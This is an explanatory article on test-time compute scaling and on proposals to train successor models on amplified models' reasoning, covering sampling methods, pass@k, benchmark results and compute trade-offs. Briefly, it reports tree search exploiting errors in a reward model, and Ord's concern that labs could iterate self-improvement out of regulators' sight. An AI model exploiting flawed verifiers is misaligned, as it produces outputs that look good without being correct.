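# Test-time compute scaling and the use of model reasoning as pre-training data

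## Test-time compute and the proposal to train on what it produces

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation that a trained language model uses while it answers a question. Developers can increase it by letting the model write out more intermediate steps, or by sampling many answers and picking one. The extra computation often turns a wrong answer into a right one. It also produces a worked solution that the model could not have produced reliably in one quick attempt. Since early 2025, several writers have proposed training the next model on these solutions. That model would start from a higher level, search better and produce better data in turn. How much this loop could achieve depends partly on where in training the solutions are used, so this section describes the stages of training first.

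### The stages of training

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) gives a rule of thumb of about 0.8 English words per token. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses a corpus of trillions of tokens and adjusts the model to predict each one from those before it. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the corpus, so a token adds more to this sum when the model gave it a low probability. The objective treats text from people and text from models the same way, so adding solved problems to the corpus is technically easy, but the model also learns from any errors in them. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

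Mid-training is a later part of pre-training that uses a smaller, selected mixture of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and treats mid-training as a separate phase, shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it as a bridging stage that strengthens chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, while the model keeps its general competence.

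Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely and penalised ones less likely. Verifiable rewards come from a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs a piece of code against tests. Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models that write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text between the question and the answer.

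In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and code for every stage of building one family of models, and reported how long each stage took. For the version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the stages ran as follows.

| Stage | Training material | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, academic PDFs among them | 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024 |
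| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs, rich in code and mathematics, with some instruction data and reasoning traces | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | about 1 day |
| Post-training | supervised fine-tuning, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | about 9 days |

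The whole training run took about 56 days and would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Everything up to the finished base model took about five times as long as post-training, so a loop that has to repeat pre-training in every iteration will be slow. Ettinger and colleagues already include reasoning traces before post-training, adding them to the mid-training mixture to prepare the model for the later stages.

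### Why the idea arose in late 2024

For several years, developers had improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training with more parameters, text and chips. In November 2024, two news reports cast doubt on this approach. In the Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Hu and Tong (2024) that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Three unnamed sources also described delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

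A Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, said that OpenAI's new model, known internally as Orion, fell short on coding questions outside its training data, partly because there was too little code to train on. It also said that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

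Nearly all of this came from anonymous insiders, and models can still be improving when the gains are disappointing for the cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that he would bet on the scaling laws (the observed regularities linking size, data and computation to performance) continuing to hold, though he was not certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, records that developers continued to pre-train larger models through 2025, but that a growing share of the improvement came from post-training and from computation at the time of use.

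The second worry was that developers would run out of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 the same group had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised the estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm. The group also estimated that, after the text runs out, training larger models on the same stock could still bring gains equivalent to up to two orders of magnitude more computation before progress levels off.

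Still, the stock of data is finite. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever spoke of "peak data" and said that "we have but one internet", The Decoder reported. Villalobos and colleagues named synthetic data, or model-generated text, as one way past the limit, but cautioned that it had so far reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding.

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, after the first of the two worries was raised and before the second. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement, reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time per answer. It added that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those of pre-training. The approach used computation to produce better answers without depending on another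 supply of text as large as the internet. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning traces from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

### Branwen's comment

In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, argued in an online comment that much of the value of a model like o1 comes from using its solutions to train its successor, rather than from releasing it to customers. Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the comment's central passage on 16 January.

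Suppose, for illustration, that o1 solves a hard problem in three out of a hundred attempts. A check against the known answer identifies those three. They probably contain false starts, so an editing step removes these and leaves transcripts that go directly from the problem to the answer. The next model trains on the edited transcripts and tends to find the right approach earlier than o1 did. Branwen described this as training "a more refined intuition". The new model can then try problems that o1 never solved.

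Branwen argued that search raises a score immediately, but the gains then level off. Beyond that point, he said, a better model to guide the search helps more than additional search, and the successful attempts are suitable data for training one. He inferred from outside OpenAI that the sequence from GPT-4o through o1 to o3 was the start of this process.

If Branwen was right, most of the computation would move inside the laboratory. Generating attempts takes far more computation than fine-tuning on the few that succeed, so nearly all the data centres' time would go to search. Customers would receive either the finished model, to run with little search, or a smaller one distilled from it (trained to reproduce its output). They might never see the intermediate models. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a costlier version of o1. He doubted that customers' sessions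 provided much training data, since business accounts are exempt from training unless they opt in.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which lists data shortage first among the bottlenecks to progress, puts more weight on public use. It argues that millions or billions of users, together with heavy spending on test-time improvement of a base model's outputs, could build up data just beyond that model's abilities. It also cites evidence that naive repeated training on self-generated data leads to a plateau or even decline.

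Branwen was more guarded than many who repeated his idea. He did not think that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence or was about to. He first wanted to see far transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on quite different ones. Without it, he wrote, o1-style training might resemble reinforcement learning from human feedback, the earlier method of tuning models to people's preferences, and be a trick that raises benchmark scores once before progress returns to its usual pace. This is a serious qualification because the easy and reliable checks are in mathematics and programming. If the gains are also confined to those fields, the loop makes the model much better at them and leaves its other abilities roughly where they were.

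### Ord's two versions

A month later, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished two proposals that Branwen's comment had not separated. In his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which the research organisation Forethought published on 13 February 2025, he considers what follows if laboratories use test-time compute during training instead of to answer customers' questions.

In the more modest version of the proposal, a laboratory uses an amplified model (one running with a large amount of test-time compute) to write synthetic data, then pre-trains a new base model on it. Ord argues that developers lack high-quality text rather than text in general, since the indexed web still holds about 30 times as many unused tokens as GPT-4-level pre-training consumes. Court documents in a case against Meta show that its Llama 3 team decided to train on LibGen, an illegal repository of copyrighted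 books, which an internal message described as essential for reaching state-of-the-art results. Ord takes this as a strong sign that good text is scarce. One company's conduct is weak evidence about the whole industry, though it is consistent with the report about Orion and its missing code.

For mathematics and programming, developers could run reasoning models until they find correct and efficient solutions, then add those to the corpus. Programs can't mark essays, so Ord suggests generating many, editing them over several rounds, and keeping only those that rate highest for originality, importance of insight and lack of detectable errors. The results can only be as good as the judge, which at this scale would presumably be another model. The same kind of assessment could also filter out weaker human-written documents. If all this works, pre-training can grow again, though Ord expects little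 more from it than an extension of the existing way of scaling.

His other version could change the pace. Write M₀ for the starting model and A(M₀) for the same model after amplification, with a vast number of calls to M₀ behind each answer. A(M₀) is better than M₀ and much more expensive to run. Distillation now trains a new model, M₁, to give A(M₀)'s final answers without the intermediate work. M₁ should end up somewhat below A(M₀) but above M₀, with no extra computation per answer. The laboratory then amplifies M₁ and repeats the procedure:

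M_{k+1} = distil(A(M_k))

Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which used this method to improve from random play to a level far beyond the best human players. He imagines doing the same with language models, starting with GPT-4o as M₀. M₁ could be a new model or M₀ with further fine-tuning, and either way a round might take much less time than the interval between major pre-training runs. He considers this arguably a form of recursive self-improvement. He also expects less of it to be visible to outsiders. He reads the EU's AI Act as requiring oversight of such a model only when it is deployed, so a company could improve its best models without anyone else knowing.

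Branwen's clean transcripts and Ord's distilled answers are both meant to replace a long search with a short route, whereas the traces in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture prepare the model to write long reasoning itself. A model trained on the transcripts or distilled answers should need less test-time compute for a given answer, while one trained on the traces may well use more and benefit more from it. Experiments with "reasoning data" can therefore measure different things.

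Ord acknowledges that the repeated version may fail. It may plateau quickly, once M_k has nothing more to learn from A(M_k). AlphaGo Zero did plateau, but only at a superhuman level. Each distillation may require a model with many more parameters, making each round more expensive than the last. Single rounds may take too long, the process may need too many of them, or the engineering obstacles may take years to overcome. In a footnote, Ord adds that the method may work only in some domains, such as mathematics and coding, which would give superhuman ability in several fields but not all. This is close to Branwen's doubt about transfer.

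### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about the data loop tend to mix three claims, and they need different evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that a student model learns from a stronger teacher. Supporting it only requires training a model on a better model's reasoning traces and showing that it outscores an otherwise identical model trained without them. Such a result explains how ability spreads to smaller or later models, but not how the best existing model could improve, since that model has no stronger teacher.

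It is harder to show that a model improves by training on its own output. M₁, which is trained on selected output of A(M₀), has to beat M₀ when both use the same test-time compute. Otherwise M₁ may have learned only to write longer answers, which improves results but takes more compute per question. If a stronger model wrote the first examples, graded the steps or edited the transcripts, part of the gain comes from that model rather than from M₀'s own output.

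Ord's repeated version and Branwen's picture of one o-model training the next both depend on the further claim that the improvement continues over rounds. Supporting that claim requires a sequence of models, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which the gains do not shrink to nothing, because one successful round could be followed by a plateau. Ord's modest version requires only one good batch of synthetic data, which would let pre-training grow once more even if a second batch added nothing.

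## How more thinking at test time raises accuracy

Branwen's comment and Ord's essay both assume that a model answers better when it spends more computation on each question. The model's parameters do not change, so the improvement depends on how developers use the extra computation. Four methods are common, and they stop improving at different points. Some need a verifier, which is anything that judges an answer or a step.

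### Four ways to spend more computation

Majority voting is the simplest method. The model answers the same question N times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and a program returns the most common final answer. This needs no verifier, but the answers must be short enough to match exactly, as with numbers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%. A vote over a hundred attempts will then almost always be right. If one wrong answer instead appears in 35% of attempts, more attempts make that answer more likely to win. Accuracy stops improving once there are enough attempts to show which answer the model gives most often.

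Best-of-N sampling also starts with N independent attempts, but a verifier scores them and the program returns the one with the highest score. The verifier may be a proof checker, software tests or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how good an answer is. A correct answer can be selected even if only one attempt reaches it. With an exact checker, accuracy keeps rising as long as further attempts solve problems that earlier ones did not. A trained verifier makes mistakes, though, and each further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get a high score. Some developers combine this method with voting by adding up the scores of all attempts that share a final answer.

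Developers can instead put the extra computation into one long reasoning trace. Each token depends on the text before it, so the model can build on intermediate results, check them and go back when it finds a mistake. This method needs no verifier at test time, although developers usually use one in the reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason this way. The trace has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can process at once. Accuracy often stops improving before the trace reaches that limit, when the model starts to repeat itself or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

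Tree search needs a verifier that can score unfinished solutions, usually a process reward model, which scores single steps. In beam search, the model might write 16 possible first steps, of which the program keeps the four with the best scores. The model then writes four possible next steps for each of those, making 16 again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search has the model write k steps further before the verifier scores a step, which takes k + 1 times the computation. Tree search can save computation by dropping bad approaches early. However, a scoring error at an early step can discard a good approach, and a long search tends to find solutions that the verifier scores too highly.

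The methods also differ in speed, because independent attempts can run at the same time while a trace grows one token after another. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer traces with majority voting on competition mathematics. The longer traces needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. For a laboratory that generates training data in bulk, the number of tokens probably matters more than speed.

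### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a p = 0.02 chance of solving a problem on each of k = 64 independent attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^64, or about 27%, so pass@64 is about 73%. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

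A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it rises more slowly with k than the formula for one problem suggests. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have a quarter of its problems at p = 0.5, a quarter at 0.05, a quarter at 0.005 and a quarter at 0.0005.

| Attempts per problem | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.0005 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% |
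| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 85% |

In the mixed benchmark, ten attempts solve the easy problems, so further gains can come only from the harder ones, which need many more attempts. If every problem instead had the average success rate of 14%, ten attempts would solve 78% of the benchmark and a hundred would solve almost all of it.

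Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 22 to 25 points here. On a chart whose horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies the number of attempts by ten, the results lie close to a straight line. Such a line has the form

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is the computation spent and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. It looks like steady progress, but each equal gain multiplies the cost. In the example, going from 36% to 61% takes 90 additional attempts per problem, and going from 61% to 85% takes 900. The line also has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

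### Finding an answer and recognising it

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated sampling can go. They drew 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama 3 models, on two sets of mathematics word problems, one set of formal proofs and one of programming contests. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from software projects, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each issue. To estimate pass@k from N attempts at a problem, of which C were correct, they calculated what share of all possible selections of k attempts includes a correct one:

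1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

This avoids the bias that comes from putting the observed rate C/N into the simpler formula.

The DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

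Many of the curves were nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Brown and colleagues fitted them with pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b), where a and b are constants for each model and task, though the fit was poor in some cases, such as one model on the formal proofs. Within a model family, the curves had similar shapes but were shifted along the axis, so a better model needed fewer attempts to reach a given score, by a roughly constant factor.

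These figures assume that someone can pick out the correct attempt. For proofs and code, a checker or a set of tests does this, although tests sometimes reject correct programs. The word problems had no such checker, so Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 with the smaller Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. For more than half of the problems, the model had written a correct answer that the method did not select.

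Voting fails here because a right answer that appears in 2% of attempts loses to any wrong answer that appears in 3%, however many attempts there are. The reward model could in principle have done better by detecting sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 traces that led to correct answers on easier, grade-school problems and found that over 90% of them reasoned soundly.

It is less clear whether much weaker models reach correct answers through sound reasoning. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH when given 10,000 attempts, but only its final answers were checked. Many answers in competition mathematics are small whole numbers, which a model can hit by luck in that many tries. Training data collected from such successes would include bad reasoning.

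### Fitting the method to the problem

*Large Language Monkeys* gave every problem the same number of attempts. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a fixed compute budget raises accuracy more when the method depends on the problem. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 test problems from MATH. To measure difficulty, they drew 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by the model's success rate. They also trained a process reward model without human labels. To score each step, they had PaLM 2 finish the solution from that step many times and counted how often it reached the right answer.

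With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew towards 256 attempts, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse. Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, generally did worst with the same budget. Snell and colleagues attributed this to the search exploiting errors in the reward model. Some of the solutions it favoured ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps.

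Results differed widely between problems, which the average did not show. Beam search got worse with more computation on the two easiest groups of problems, but it consistently beat best-of-N on the next two. No method made much progress on the hardest group, as one would expect when the model almost never writes a correct solution.

Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers, on examples with up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Accuracy rose gradually with each revision, even beyond the four seen in training. But the model had only been trained to revise wrong answers, and it changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones in the next revision. The researchers therefore chose the final answer from the whole chain of revisions, by vote or with a verifier. With this selection, a chain was slightly more accurate than the same number of independent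 attempts. Spending the entire budget on one chain worked best for easy questions, while splitting it among several parallel chains often worked best for harder ones.

Choosing the best method for each difficulty group matched or nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 attempts instead of 64. This excludes the computation used to measure difficulty. Drawing 2,048 answers per problem takes eight times as much computation as the largest search in the experiment, so the saving depends on finding a way to judge difficulty with much less computation. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found with other models that the best method also depends on the model and the verifier, which makes a general rule for choosing a method less likely.

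### The o1 curves and the s1 experiment

In 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 became more accurate with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. Two plots showed these gains on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American secondary-school students, with computation on a logarithmic axis. The plots measured pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, so the results did not depend on picking the right answer out of many.

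A comment on *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, argues that the axes for training and test-time compute probably cover very different amounts of computation. A company can afford to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but not on each answer. Similar slopes would therefore not mean that an extra dollar improves accuracy equally in training and at test time.

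Sampling many attempts still helped a model that already wrote long reasoning traces. On the 2024 exam, o1 scored about 74% with one attempt per problem. *Test-time compute*, an online history of the method, reports 93% for the same model when a trained scoring function picks from 1,000 attempts. The gain was about 19 points, or roughly six for each tenfold increase in attempts.

OpenAI didn't publish how it had trained o1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar behaviour. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining examples from across subjects, favouring longer traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips.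 Training on all 59,029 examples brought no substantial further gain, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave much worse results.

A method called budget forcing controlled how long the resulting model reasoned. If a trace reached the limit, the program inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, which forced the model to answer. If the model produced that marker too early, the program replaced it with "Wait", and the model often rechecked its work. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then corrected the count to three after the program added "Wait".

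The original Qwen model solved eight of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME (26.7%). Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning traces raised that to 15 (50.0%), and budget forcing, which inserts "Wait" to make the model think longer, raised it to 17 (56.7%). Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning, and the well-known gain from forced longer thinking was two problems on one exam. Budget forcing added 0.4 points on 500 problems from MATH and three points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gain flattened after about six insertions of "Wait", and too many could send the model into loops.

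### Effort levels and harnesses in 2026

Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, often through named effort levels. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports how OpenAI's newest model performed at six effort levels on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, ran the model with two harnesses, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long histories.

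| Effort level | Score and total cost, Standard | Score and total cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, moving from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points. Switching to the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort added 35.9 points and cut the cost by a third. With that harness, effort made almost no difference, because even the lowest score was close to 100%. Anyone who compared a Standard score at low effort with a Provider Adapter score at high effort would wrongly attribute the gain to longer thinking, when most of it came from better memory.

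Higher effort also cost less in total, plausibly because more reasoning per move led to fewer wasted moves and fewer requests to the model. Effort level is therefore a poor measure of total computation in long interactive tasks, and these results do not form a curve of accuracy against cost like the one for repeated sampling. On its benchmark leaderboard, ARC Prize notes a more familiar pattern, in which a model's score typically levels off as reasoning time increases.

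Accuracy also depends on the model. In September 2026, Astra scored the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's combined index of several benchmarks, at about 40% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, fixed the token limit at 2.5 million for a set of short cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest of these, clearly ahead of the trend set by earlier models. A larger token allowance can't explain that improvement, because the limit was fixed.

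But for longer tasks, the same institute found that the token limit itself held models back. Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the budget ran out. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* that newer models benefited disproportionately from larger budgets. The gains from a better model and from more tokens therefore don't simply add up, because newer models are better partly through their ability to use a long run productively.

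### Fixed budgets and repeated attempts on open problems

Research mathematics is a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check, so recognising a correct solution was almost automatic once the model had found one.

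Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but that cost $405. It exceeded the limit because the testers had calculated its spending at an older model's lower prices, and they later excluded the result.

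They then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures. It resolved two of these in every attempt (six out of six and four out of four), the conjecture from the $405 run in two out of four, and the remaining two in one out of three each. Adamczewski and Bloom also report 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, all unsuccessful.

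The chance of success evidently varied widely between problems, as in the invented benchmark above. If the average success rate per attempt were above about 1.7%, there would be less than a 5% chance of 172 failures in a row. Some of these conjectures may still be solvable in a few hundred attempts, while for others p may be effectively zero. We can't tell from the failures which are which.

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per resolved conjecture. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture. These figures fit the pattern of each further success costing more, but they are not a measured scaling curve, because the settings varied and some of the money was spent resolving the same conjectures again.

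Some of the spending went on writing proofs in formal language rather than finding the mathematical argument. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later formal version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, largely because the Lean library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore find the right argument but exhaust its budget before finishing the formal proof.

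According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them by 29 October 2026, with many of the solutions coming from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI keeps these solutions separate from its own runs because they did not follow the benchmark's protocol. The solutions show that more of the problems were solvable than Astra's attempts suggested, but not how much of the difference was due to computation.

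### When longer thinking fails to help

On many ordinary questions, more thinking soon stops raising accuracy. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a sufficient budget as the smallest token budget at and above which a model keeps at least 95% of its unrestricted accuracy. For grade-school problems and for MATH, this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. On AIME, accuracy never stabilized, because some reasoning traces failed to reach a conclusion at any length.

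*ReasonLab* (2026) found that switching reasoning on greatly improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but that raising the reasoning allowance after that helped only slightly. This is partly because the models used only 7% to 20% of their allowance at medium effort, and raising a limit that a model never reaches doesn't add any computation.

For harder mathematics, by contrast, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that tight token limits cut accuracy substantially. It tested six recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash, with limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and compared the results with those at a limit of 256,000. Models that normally wrote shorter traces lost less accuracy, and trace length predicted the loss better than unrestricted accuracy did. The ranking of models can therefore change with the limit, and *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You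 Let Them* (2026) found that the accuracy curves of different models do cross.

Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) inserted "Wait" to prolong reasoning, as s1 did. Accuracy first rose, but it fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as the average trace grew from 1,100 to 15,980 tokens. However, models are not usually forced to continue after they have finished, and one that stops on its own may behave differently.

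*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also tested models without such forcing, on logic puzzles that ask which attributes belong together in a grid. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved with longer reasoning, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 did not consistently rise or fall. Several other models did worse with longer reasoning on small grids and better on the largest ones. For models that read images, *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that extra tokens helped on questions that required reasoning, but often made no difference or led to more errors on questions that mainly required seeing the image correctly.

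In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which more thinking stops helping. They tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, with token limits from 500 to 16,000. The better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% to a peak of 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9%. They also counted how often answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong as the limit grew, and concluded that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones beyond about 7,000 tokens.

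These numbers are inconsistent. With 60 problems and one fixed answer to each, accuracy can only change in steps of 1.7 points, so a fall of 0.9 points is impossible. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the study reports 61 harmful changes and 43 helpful ones, yet slightly higher accuracy at the end than at the start. Its examples of models abandoning correct answers are still informative, but its precise turning points are unreliable.

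Stopping earlier would fix only part of the problem. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Removing the wasted tokens reduces compute but doesn't improve accuracy. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* found that harmful overthinking depends mainly on the model and less on the question. If so, better training could reduce it, and a decline in accuracy measured in one model may not appear in its successor.

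## How much training compute a unit of test-time compute replaces

In Ord's repeated version of the loop, an amplified model A(M₀) teaches M₁, which ends up somewhere between M₀ and A(M₀) in performance. One round can therefore gain at most the gap between M₀ and A(M₀). Accuracy is an awkward unit for this gap because ten points near the top of a benchmark can be much harder to gain than ten points in the middle. Several researchers have instead measured the gap by how much more training compute M₀ would have needed to score as well as A(M₀). If a hundredfold increase in test-time compute replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, a student that learned everything from its teacher would match a model trained with ten times as much compute as M₀.

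### Measured rates

Jones (2021) made an early measurement in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained agents of many sizes with DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Each position in the search takes one run of the network, so Jones could change a trained agent's test-time compute by changing how many positions it searched. An agent trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Once the search is down to a single position, more training can't replace any more of it.

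Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute replaced each other so readily, because choosing one move takes far less computation than training. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Language models show a similar difference in scale. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the rule of thumb that one run of a model uses about the square root of its training compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and one run, which produces one token, takes about 3 × 10¹¹. A thousand-token answer therefore takes 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. With a million times as much test-time compute, the answer would still use only a thousandth of the training compute. But a data loop needs a whole corpus of answers, and producing a thousand at that level would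 take as much compute as training GPT-3.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiments, and found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on how well the agent already plays. For weak agents, about 40 times as much search replaced 10 times as much training, while for strong agents, 13 times as much search replaced 40 times as much training. Close to perfect play, search and training were no longer interchangeable, because larger networks could not reach that level without more search.

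They also estimated how far training and test-time compute can be traded using other methods, up to the point where the rate became worse than six to one. The table gives their results as multiples, converted from orders of magnitude.

| Method | Training compute | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Hex | up to 40 times less | 40 times more |
| Sampling programs, every attempt checked | up to 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |
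| Sampling programs, ten attempts submitted | up to 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Smaller model, more training text | 16 times more | up to 5 times less |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | about 10 times more | about 10 times less |

The two rows on sampling programs both rest on results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, but they differ in the verifier. In the second row, an imperfect filter has to choose the ten attempts, so accuracy levels off. The million-fold figure is shaky because it extends a fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson say they have low confidence in it. On mathematics problems, the same kind of curve flattened even when any correct attempt counted.

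For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected one to two orders of magnitude of extra test-time compute to replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. For tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or can be split into easier parts, two to three orders of magnitude might replace about two. Combining methods can extend this range, but methods that work in the same way tend to interfere with each other. Training compute grows by roughly two orders of magnitude from one GPT generation to the next, so on suitable tasks a teacher given extra test-time compute could be about a generation ahead of its own base model. These estimates predate reasoning models, and Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data to estimate a rate for chains of thought.

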